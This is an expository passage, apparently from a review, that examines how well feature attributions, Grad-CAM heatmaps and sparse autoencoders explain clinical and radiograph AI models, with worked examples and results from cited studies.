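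Even when a model has only one input, the attribution doesn't show how a small change in that input would affect the output. Suppose the reference lactate is 1 millimole per litre, the patient's is 4, and the output is 10% at the reference and 30% for the patient. Completeness requires attributions to add up to the difference between the two outputs, so lactate receives +20 percentage points. One model's output might rise steadily between 1 and 4, while another's might climb to 60% at 3 and then fall, passing through 30% at 4. Lowering the patient's lactate slightly would lower the first model's output and raise the second's, although the attribution is the same for both.

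In the theorem, a user wants to tell two such behaviours apart near one patient, for example rising from falling, and has only the attributions to go on. Whatever rule she uses,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the chances that someone reading the attribution correctly recognises each of two possible model behaviours. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule for inferring the behaviour from the attribution is guaranteed to do better. In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model unchanged for inputs close to the patient's and change it for more distant ones until the attribution takes any value they choose.

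The theorem assumes that the input is continuous, that some of the reference data lie outside the range around the patient that the user is asking about, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to include the bent ones. Common neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and most methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem as stated does not cover the yes-or-no inputs of models A to D, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that it would extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values.

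This is a worst-case result, because the user's rule has to work for every model in the family. Training might well produce only models on which such a rule works. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then tested whether the attributions predicted the direction of the change in output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method performed at about chance. None of the data came from patients (the datasets covered subjects such as wine, credit, chess and handwritten digits), so the problem may be larger or smaller in clinical models.

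Scores near zero can mislead too, because an input that adds 10 points in one setting and removes 10 in another can have an average effect of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this inference isn't guaranteed to be correct, but they don't show that the study's conclusions were wrong.

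They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. For models A, B and C, one extra run with a normal blood pressure is enough, but continuous inputs need more. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in output within a 5% change in input. Five random runs would detect it in a single input about 92% of the time, by their formula. For ten pixels changing together, they calculate that a sensitivity of over 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

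### When two methods disagree

A data scientist can run several attribution methods on the same prediction and compare the lists of important features. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who do this, all at technology and finance companies, and 21 of them (84%) had often come across disagreements between methods. Later papers often quote this figure, and *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) even attributes it to a "large practitioner study".

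The interviewees cared about which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. They didn't mind that the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k inputs that two lists share. The team then compared six explanation methods on models for reoffending, credit, news articles and everyday photographs.

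In the reoffending data, which have only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants. For news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words at the same rank. For photographs, agreement depended heavily on the unit being ranked. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when both ranked large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when ranking single pixels. Disagreement also tended to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model.

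Krishna and colleagues also asked users how they settle such conflicts. Of the 14 who had encountered them at work, seven had personal rules, such as trusting the newer method, and five had no solution. Only two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better. When shown pairs of conflicting lists, participants often chose the one that matched their intuition, which tests whether a list is plausible but not whether it is faithful to the model.

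Two lists of important features can disagree and both be correct. For model A, LIME gives 26.7 and the Shapley value is 20 because the two methods measure different things. Agreement between lists also proves little, since LIME with equal weighting agrees perfectly with Shapley values on models A, B and C, and both miss the same thing.

Which network has the most *stable* explanations can also depend on the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest radiographs into five classes, and compared each network's heatmaps before and after a final round of training. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. Their main measure was the overlap between the highlighted areas, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable at 0.777, ahead of DenseNet201 at 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201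 led InceptionV3 by 0.690 to 0.643. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, but the third network, ResNet50V2, came last with both methods. Still, a manufacturer could truthfully advertise either of the top two as the more stable network by choosing the method. A heatmap may also change because the network itself changed during training, so stability is not evidence of faithfulness, which has to be tested separately.

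### Does a faithful explanation have to be the model itself?

Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any other explanation must be wrong about the model somewhere. Her opponents largely accept this. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in the LIME paper that complete faithfulness is often impossible without a complete description of the model. The two sides disagree about how much harm the mismatch does. Rudin concludes that for important decisions people should use models simple enough to need no separate explanation.

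The dilemma does not apply to every explanation, because a statement can be incomplete without being false. "With a normal blood pressure, this patient's score would be 10%" is true of model A and much shorter than most models. The Shapley value of 20 is also true as an average, and it becomes false only if someone reads it as the effect of correcting the blood pressure. However, LIME's formula for model A gives wrong outputs, and the dilemma does apply to explanations like that.

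Hatherley and colleagues reply with an argument from the philosopher Andrés Páez. Scientists learn from idealised models and thought experiments that are literally false; physics students, for example, learn a lot from frictionless planes. Páez argues that an account of a black box can also give understanding without being a true representation of it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) adds that such accounts need explicit limits, and that users must stay aware of where the accounts depart from the truth.

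This condition is hard to meet at the bedside. A physicist knows that friction is missing and roughly how much it matters, but a doctor who reads "+20, +20" doesn't know whether she is dealing with model A, B or C, and she can't tell from the list how far off it might be. Oh admits that he has not made his limits measurable.

The reply works best for research. Oh's main example is a study in which Klein and colleagues trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. The explanations highlighted nerve tissue and cells other than the insulin-producing ones that most theories focus on. They also led the researchers to suspect that islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells, lie closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The researchers then measured the distances and tested the difference statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass index. Once the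 measurements confirmed the idea, it no longer mattered whether the explanations had described the network correctly.

A feature ranking can also help engineers find faults, provided that they check what they find. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy. LIME's lists of important words included "Posting", which comes from the message header and has nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing it were in the atheist class, which anyone could confirm by counting. In the same way, a ranking could reveal that a medical tool relies on a patient number that happens to predict the diagnosis.

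Hatherley and colleagues think explanations offer more than this. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changed inputs, and they argue that doctors who can do this have some causal understanding of the tool. That may well be true of models that mostly add up their inputs, like model B. With model A or C, the same reasoning would lead a doctor to the wrong prediction. Hatherley and colleagues also claim that explanations can make doctors working with a tool more accurate, but testing that claim depends more on trials with doctors than on philosophy.

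Finally, they say that an explanation can help a clinician justify a decision even if it doesn't match the model's reasoning. In a footnote, they describe a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money when he is really worried about his own position. Lack of money may be a good justification, but they concede that it isn't a reliable guide to action, because he would still say no if the money became available. A patient who hears that her low blood pressure accounted for 20 points could face a similar problem, since in model C her score would not change if her blood pressure returned to normal.

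## Do heatmaps show what an image model relied on?

LIME and SHAP can both rank the parts of an image, but many heatmaps in medical imaging come from a method built for image networks. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, described how to make a heatmap from the last features that a network computes before its score. For the radiograph classifier and its oedema score, it works like this:

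1. The software runs the radiograph through the network and keeps the last features, which are 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 numbers. Aₖ(p) is the value of feature k at position p.
2. It calculates how much the oedema score would change if each of these numbers rose slightly. This is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradient over the 100 positions, which gives one importance weight αₖ for each feature.
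4. At each position, it multiplies every feature's value by its weight and adds up the results.
5. It replaces negative totals with zero.
6. It stretches the 10 by 10 grid to the size of the radiograph and colours it.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to L(p) = max(0, α₁A₁(p) + α₂A₂(p) + … + α₁₀₂₄A₁₀₂₄(p)).

The finished heatmap looks smoother than the data behind it, because each of the 100 values covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels and the software blends them. It also leaves out evidence against the finding. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative totals because in everyday photographs these probably belong to other objects, such as a cat next to the dog being identified. On a radiograph, a negative total may come from a clear patch of lung that lowered the oedema score, and a radiologist might well want to see it.

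### The same sum in a different order

For networks that average their last features, as the radiograph classifier does, the heatmap has an exact relation to the score. The score is the constant b plus the weighted averages wₖaₖ. With each average written out,

score − b = Σₖ wₖ × (1/100) Σₚ Aₖ(p)

The order in which one adds numbers makes no difference, so one can add over the features first and the positions second:

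score − b = (1/100) Σₚ M(p), where M(p) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(p)

M is the class activation map, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced before Grad-CAM. The average of M over all positions is exactly the score minus the constant.

In this case, Grad-CAM gives the same map M, except that the values are divided by 100 and the negative ones are set to zero. This is because raising Aₖ(p) by 1 at any position p raises the average aₖ by 1/100 and therefore the score by wₖ/100, so αₖ is wₖ/100. Chapagai and colleagues compared the two calculations on eight radiographs and found that the results differed by at most 0.0000153 on a scale where the highest value was 31.25.

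A small example has four positions and two features, with weights 2 and −1. The first feature's values are 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the second's are 0, 0, 2 and 0. Their averages are 1 and 0.5, so the score minus the constant is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The class activation map is 6, 2, −2 and 0, and its average is also 1.5.

A heatmap over the lungs doesn't confirm that a model's oedema flag is correct, though a radiologist may feel that it does, because both come from the same features and weights. The heatmap does add the location of the evidence, which the flag alone doesn't give, and Chapagai and colleagues tested whether location helps to spot errors.

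The heatmap is also an incomplete account of the model, because the identity covers only the last step, from the 1,024 features to the score. Each position in the grid can draw on a much wider part of the radiograph than the square the software colors for it. Knowing the location also doesn't explain why the network reached its decision. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that their coarse map can locate a cat without making clear why the network called it a tiger cat.

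### Three questions about one picture

People judge a heatmap by at least three criteria: whether it shows what the model used, whether it matches the anatomy, and whether it reveals errors. A heatmap can do well on one and badly on another. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the image background. A heatmap that highlights the background correctly shows what this classifier relied on, although it would look wrong to a radiologist.

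Lago and colleagues propose testing heatmaps first for stability, then for agreement with experts' annotations, and finally for faithfulness. A method has to pass all three tests before clinicians try it. This order saves clinicians' time, but a faithful heatmap of a model with a serious fault could fail the second test because it shows the fault.

Much of the newest evidence on all three questions comes from preprints of 2026 that await replication.

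### Does the map match the model?

A heatmap that depends on what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and made a new heatmap at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

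Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed, because their heatmaps changed when the model's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers, produced the same maps even when every weight was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a model or training data. With Integrated Gradients, randomising only the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the output, but the bird in the test photograph stayed recognisable, so someone judging by eye could have taken the heatmap for a good explanation.

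Whether a method passes such a test depends partly on the threshold for passing. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied the weight test to eight methods, using chest radiographs. A method passed if randomising the network's weights changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different radiograph would. Five methods failed on images of pneumothorax and two on images of pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation passed on both, although Adebayo and colleagues had found it insensitive to the weights.

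Chapagai and colleagues applied the weight test to their DenseNet-121 and to a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. The Grad-CAM maps for both models passed. After the final layer was randomised, the new maps had an average rank correlation with the old ones of 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the transformer. The DenseNet-121 maps were almost certain to pass, because the final layer's weights wₖ appear in the formula for every point of the map. Passing the test shows that a heatmap depends on the model, but not that the highlighted parts are the ones the model relied on.

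A more direct check is to hide part of the image and see whether the output changes. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applied this check to vision-language models that answer questions about chest radiographs, such as whether the heart is enlarged. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each image into 256 patches, filled one patch at a time with grey, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. This produced a map of which parts of the image the answer depended on, which they compared with a heatmap of the model's attention weights.

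The rank correlations between the two maps were −0.098, −0.050 and −0.168 for three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model. A faithful heatmap should give a clearly positive correlation, but all four were close to zero, with confidence intervals entirely below zero. Integrated Gradients did no better on MedGemma.

LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, was an exception, with a positive correlation of 0.137, but 99.1% of its answers stayed the same when it got only the text of the question. It barely used the image, so there was almost nothing for a heatmap to explain. MedGemma's correlations were also slightly positive on a set of Vietnamese radiographs, at 0.053 to 0.061. It therefore seems safer to conclude that attention heatmaps have little to do with what the answer depends on than that they systematically highlight the wrong places.

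CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays, doesn't provide usable attention weights, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the area that radiologists had boxed and compared the effect with that of hiding a random area of the same size. Hiding the boxed area had a far larger effect on the Vietnamese images, but there was no clear difference on a Spanish dataset. So a model can use the right region in one hospital's images and perhaps not in another's.

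Hiding one patch at a time can also miss what a model relied on. If fluid in one lung is enough for a model to report oedema and the patient has it in both, hiding any single patch may change nothing, much as correcting the blood pressure changed nothing in model C. Also, no real radiograph contains a grey square. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fillings and never got a positive correlation, but in other settings the result can depend on the filling.

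In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and made heatmaps with seven methods. They then removed patches of each scan 5% at a time, starting with those the heatmap ranked most important. If a heatmap is faithful, meaning it shows what the model relied on, the model's confidence should drop early and the area under the confidence curve should be small. As a control, they also removed patches in random order.

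| How the software removed a patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled it with black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Filled it with white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Filled it with the scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Left it out of the transformer's calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

When patches of a scan are tested only by replacing them with black, the two best methods appear hardly better than chance. The black was darker than anything in the real scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think such artefacts probably disrupted the model wherever they appeared. Leaving a patch out avoids this problem and separates the methods much better, but it requires blocking the patch in a transformer's attention step, which a convolutional network such as DenseNet-121 doesn't have.

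They also warn against comparing heatmaps that measure different things. Grad-CAM shows what raised the score for one diagnosis, while a plain attention map isn't specific to any diagnosis. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three diagnoses, its result worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 of random order. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage over attention maps may therefore come from computing its maps for a specific diagnosis.

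The MRI model was right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that an explanation must match the model even when the model is weak, but they acknowledge that the ranking of methods might differ for a stronger model.

### Does the map match the anatomy?

A heatmap's agreement with anatomy is easier to measure, since radiologists can outline a finding and software can check whether the highlighted area falls inside the outline. Arun and colleagues scored each map by how well it ranked the finding's pixels above all others, with 1 as a perfect score. They also scored the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same image for every patient.

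For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, and the fixed picture scored 0.142. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, and the fixed picture scored 0.465. Only one method, XRAI, was significantly better than the fixed picture on either task. A heatmap can therefore overlap with pneumonia fairly well without containing information about the patient, because pneumonia tends to appear in the same places.

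XRAI's heatmaps fit the anatomy best, so a hospital choosing a method by anatomical fit alone would have picked it. But XRAI failed the weight test on both datasets because its maps stayed too similar after the network had lost everything it had learned. XRAI first divides the image into regions along visible contours, which may explain why its maps fit the anatomy well and depend so little on the model.

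Arun and colleagues recommend using networks trained to outline findings when the goal is to locate them. Such networks scored 0.404 for pneumothorax and 0.596 for pneumonia, better than any heatmap. This is good advice for a radiologist looking for a small pneumothorax, but the outline comes from a different network, so it can't explain why the classifier flagged the image.

Radiologists locate findings much more reliably than heatmaps do. In 2022 Saporta and colleagues published a benchmark in which radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding on Stanford radiographs. Chapagai and colleagues used 520 of these findings and checked how often the radiologists' point and each heatmap's peak lay inside an outline drawn by other radiologists. The hit rate was 0.888 for the radiologists, 0.575 for DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map and 0.381 for the transformer's.

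Hit rates varied widely between findings. The peak of DenseNet-121's heatmap fell inside the box for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi. A heart is an easy target because it is large and always in roughly the same place. The model also did better on findings it had flagged. At Stanford, the peak was in the right place for 68.7% of these, compared with 54.1% of all outlined findings.

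A heatmap may miss because it misrepresents the model, or because it correctly shows that the model relied on something else. The hit rate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Sadanandan and Behzadan found that no heatmap method for vision-language models placed more than 22% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines. This doesn't by itself show that the methods failed, because many outlines are small, and a DenseNet-121, one of the two ordinary classifiers they used as controls, placed only 20.9% inside. The controls' heatmaps still fitted the outlines better than shuffled versions did on every measure, while two of the methods for vision-language models did no better than shuffled versions.

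The results don't separate the vision-language models from the DenseNet control as clearly as the paper suggests. MedGemma's best heatmaps, which combine attention with gradients, peaked inside the outline in 44–51% of cases, compared with 37.5% for the control. The occlusion test gives stronger evidence against the vision-language models' heatmaps, but the paper reports correlations from that test only for those models.

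### Leads to a shortcut

Heatmaps have been most useful when they highlighted parts of an image that should not matter to the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined classifiers built the way several teams had built them early in the pandemic. The radiographs of patients with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while those of patients without it came from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, therefore predicted the disease perfectly in training.

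The classifiers did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from Spain. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows, and the edges of the image. To test whether the classifiers relied on such features, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive image's letters and fell for the other, and they changed significantly more than when random patches of the same size were swapped. Moving the collarbones up to the top border of the image also raised the predicted odds.

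The heatmaps pointed to a possible shortcut here, which the swaps then confirmed. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't use such models without explanation methods, partly because a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well at both places. If more men than women have the disease in both datasets, a classifier that relies on sex will appear accurate on both.

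Some shortcuts have no specific location for a heatmap to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks designed to detect one specific kind of shortcut in a dataset. If such a network can tell the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. This method found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, a widely shared COVID-19 collection, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had put together. Sharpness is a property of the whole image, so a heatmap of a model that relies on it could highlight the lungs and look convincing.

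*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) points out that shortcuts aren't limited to COVID-19 or to particular kinds of network, and that more data doesn't necessarily remove them.

### Does the map reveal errors?

A radiologist who gets a heatmap with every flag needs it to help tell correct flags from wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps do this on 303,768 decisions per model, each about one finding on one radiograph. The radiographs came from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

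Each heatmap was summarised by its concentration on the chest, which is the share of the heat that falls within the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest takes up. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 96% of the heat, the concentration is 1.6. Evenly spread heat gives 1. For DenseNet-121, the typical value was about 1.6 for both correct and wrong flags.

They compared this with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between the score and the threshold. The table gives the AUROC of each measure for telling correct flags from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the change when they added the heatmap to an error detector that already used the model's confidence and the agreement between its outputs for the radiograph and its mirror image. They fitted the detector at the NIH beforehand, as a manufacturer would before selling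 a tool.

| Model and site | Confidence | Concentration of the heatmap | Change from adding the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

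Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the results exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site. This is probably because a confident false alarm needs strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a true alarm.

Using the heatmap made DenseNet-121's error detector worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentrated heatmaps as a sign of error, but in Hanoi such flags were more often correct. LIME and SHAP heatmaps of the same network showed a similar change between the two places, while the transformer showed no such reversal.

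Within single findings, concentration was close to useless at both hospitals, with median values of 0.51 and 0.53. Most of the reversal probably came from the mix of cases, meaning which findings the model flagged at each hospital and how often it was wrong about each. A hospital doesn't know that mix in advance, so it can't know which way to read the heatmaps.

When the researchers refitted the detector on labelled cases from each site, heatmaps still didn't improve the detection of wrong flags. They did improve the detection of missed findings somewhat, by 0.024 to 0.052, for both models at Stanford and for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. Concentrated heat on an image without a flag can be a sign of a near miss.

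Heatmaps may still contain information about errors, because Chapagai and colleagues tested only one summary of them. That summary is rather crude, since it counts heat anywhere in the chest in a heatmap's favour. A map that highlights the left lung when the pneumonia is in the right one would score well, though a radiologist might notice the mismatch.

Confidence was a modest but usable guide to which flags were correct. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. That fell to 42.1% among the half with the highest confidence, and to 50.3% among the half with the most concentrated heatmaps. At the NIH, choosing flags by their heatmaps gave slightly worse results than keeping all of them.

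Heatmaps do not help with the unsuitable threshold that made DenseNet-121 miss nearly all cases of oedema at Stanford, because the formula for the heatmap contains the features and their weights but not the threshold. Moving the threshold changes which patients are flagged but does not change their heatmaps. A tool that shows heatmaps only with its flags would have shown none for the missed patients.

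DenseNet-121's sensitivity for an enlarged heart also fell, from 0.409 to 0.136, at Stanford, and the transformer detected no oedema there. Some sensitivities rose, such as the transformer's for atelectasis (the partial collapse of a lung), which went from 0.495 to 0.700. A hospital therefore can't correct the problem by lowering every threshold by the same amount. It needs labelled local cases for each finding, and Chapagai and colleagues think these are better used to re-tune thresholds and confidence scores than to calibrate heatmaps.

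## Can a model's weights and internal features be read?

Anyone can download the roughly seven million weights of the radiograph classifier that Chapagai and colleagues released, but reading them wouldn't show how the classifier recognises oedema. A weight of 0.013, for example, is only a measure of how strongly one internal number counts in the calculation of another, and it can't be interpreted without knowing what those two numbers stand for.

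Weights are also partly arbitrary. Suppose an engineer changed the earlier layers so that feature 517 came out twice as large on every image, then halved its weight in the score for every finding. All the scores would stay the same. Many different lists of weights can therefore produce the same scores, so a large weight doesn't prove that a feature is important.

Engineers learn more from activations than from weights. Activations are the values that a model's internal features take for a particular image. Engineers can collect the radiographs with the highest values for a given feature and look for what they have in common, but they may find several unrelated patterns.

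### Several meanings in one unit

In this section, "units" are the model's own internal numbers, and "features" are the patterns that researchers extract from them. A tiny network with two units might have to record three things: haze as (1, 0), a catheter as (0, 1) and a pacemaker as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit is then active for both haze and pacemakers, which are unrelated.

With three patterns and two units, some patterns must share units. This does little harm if the patterns rarely occur together, because the two values are usually enough for later layers to identify which pattern is present. But an image with slight haze and a faint catheter could also give (0.7, 0.7), and the network would then process it as an image of a pacemaker.

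Researchers call this sharing superposition. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) explain that a model in superposition represents more patterns than it has units, so single units no longer match single concepts. This account assumes that patterns add together, which the team tested on MedCLIP, a model trained on chest radiographs and their reports. They pasted two radiographs into opposite corners of a blank image and tried to write MedCLIP's 512 values for the combined image as a weighted sum of its values for the originals.

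Across 100,000 pairs, the two weights averaged 0.49 each. The predicted and actual values pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. These results support the assumption, although two radiographs side by side are an easier case than two diseases in one lung.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, which stays unchanged. The one for MedCLIP rewrites the 512 values, x, as 8,192 new ones, z, almost all of them zero. It works like this:

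1. Encoding: z = max(0, W(x − b) + c). Each row of the weight table W checks for one pattern, and negative results become zero. The constants b and c come from training too.
2. Reconstruction: x̂ = Vz + b. Each column of the table V is the direction of one feature, meaning the unit values that go with it. The autoencoder multiplies the directions of the active features by their strengths and adds them up.
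3. Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z₈₁₉₂). The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activation, so that using few features is cheaper. Training adjusts W, V, b and c until the loss is small across many images.

In the two-unit example, an autoencoder could have one feature each for haze, catheters and pacemakers. It could then reconstruct (0.7, 0.7) perfectly as either 0.7 haze plus 0.7 catheter or 1 pacemaker. The first adds 1.4λ to the loss and the second adds 1λ, so training favours the pacemaker. The penalty separates patterns that share units in this way, but this assumes that simple combinations are the right ones. The assumption fails on the image with slight haze and a faint catheter, where the autoencoder would activate the pacemaker feature instead of the other two.

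Some autoencoders replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest values. In either case the new features have no names, so somebody has to look at the images that activate each one and work out what it means. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, developers choose the concepts' names before training.

### What the rewriting leaves out

For the last step of the radiograph classifier, one could write down exactly what an autoencoder leaves unexplained. Suppose an engineer trained one on the 1,024 averages that go into the oedema score. Let w be the list of oedema weights, vⱼ the direction of feature j, and e the part of the averages that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Because this step only multiplies and adds,

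score = constant + z₁(w·v₁) + z₂(w·v₂) + … + w·e

where w·v means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the features with names contribute 0.9 points on one image, those without names 0.4, and w·e the remaining 0.2, then 0.6 of the 1.5 points are residual opacity. Even the 0.9 points are explained only from these features onwards, since the sum doesn't show how the network computed them from the pixels.

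Published studies usually report R² instead, the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reconstructs. With an R² of 0.94, the unreconstructed 6% could contain a rare finding that decides the output for a few patients, because w·e depends on the direction of the error as well as its size.

A high R² doesn't show that the features mean anything, either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images from ten institutions to study two foundation models, which developers train once on many images and then reuse for different tasks. The models were BiomedParse, which is biomedical, and DINOv3, which is general-purpose. R² reached 0.941 for BiomedParse, but it still reached 0.915 when BiomedParse had random weights, which contain no information about anatomy.

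Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the same point with artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

Another measure is how much performance a classifier loses when it gets the new features instead of the original activations. With only ten features, BiomedParse kept 87.8% of its AUROC on tasks such as recognising which organs an image shows. This percentage overstates the result, because pure guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is already 55% of the 0.907 reached with the original activations. The ten features reached about 0.80, or roughly 73% of the original activations' advantage over guessing. The dataset also excluded pathological cases, so the result doesn't show that ten features are enough to find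 a disease.

Replacing a clinical model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's features reduced predictive performance much more on one dataset than on another. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied FlatASCEND, a model with 14.5 million weights that predicts the next event in a patient's health record. They used its activations from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. On records from 208 hospitals, the autoencoder's features had an AUROC of 0.871, against 0.880 for the original activations. On records from a single hospital, the features had 0.836 against 0.914, and simply counting the events in each record did better than the features, at 0.864.

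The largest gap is in naming the features. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder with 16,384 features to look for nameable ones in MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest radiographs. For nearly every feature, the language model GPT-4o read 50 examples, wrote a short description, and then used it to predict whether the feature would be active on up to 200 new examples.

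The predictions had an F1 above 0.75 for only 288 features (1.8%). For 46% of features, the F1 was below 0.5, which is roughly the level of guessing. The good descriptions covered chest tubes and a calcified aorta, but also the use of the word "however" in a report. GPT-4o saw only text, so it may have failed on features that a radiologist looking at the images could have named. Bouzid and colleagues report that they accidentally reversed a setting in the autoencoder, which seems to have made its features slightly less interpretable.

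For MedCLIP, Renzulli and colleagues had MedGemma name the features from the radiographs themselves. MedGemma then picked out the images that matched each name, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The researchers list 21 different descriptions with an accuracy of 70% or more, compared with two for MedCLIP's own units, although 30% of the 8,192 features were never active. Nine of the 21 descriptions mention oedema, often combined with something else, such as an enlarged heart or a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), so an engineer looking for a single oedema feature would have to choose between them.

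Wesp and colleagues got better results with an easier test. MedGemma described the 100 features from each model that scored best for responding to one consistent set of organs. A second run of MedGemma then had to choose the right description for each feature from five options. It chose correctly for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, where guessing would give about 20. However, the second run used the same images that the descriptions came from, and the wrong options described other features, which may have responded to a different part of the body. Both runs could also make the same mistakes because they used the same model.

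### Does the feature drive the output?

The names for the features of MedCLIP, BiomedParse and DINOv3 are based on correlation. Each feature was named for what the images that activated it had in common, but nobody changed the feature to see how it affected an output. A model can represent oedema internally and still base its answer on something else.

Researchers can test directly whether a feature affects a model's output by removing it. They run the model up to a certain layer, subtract the feature's contribution from the activations (x − zⱼvⱼ), let the model finish, and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. They also need to remove other features as a control, because any disturbance might change the answer.

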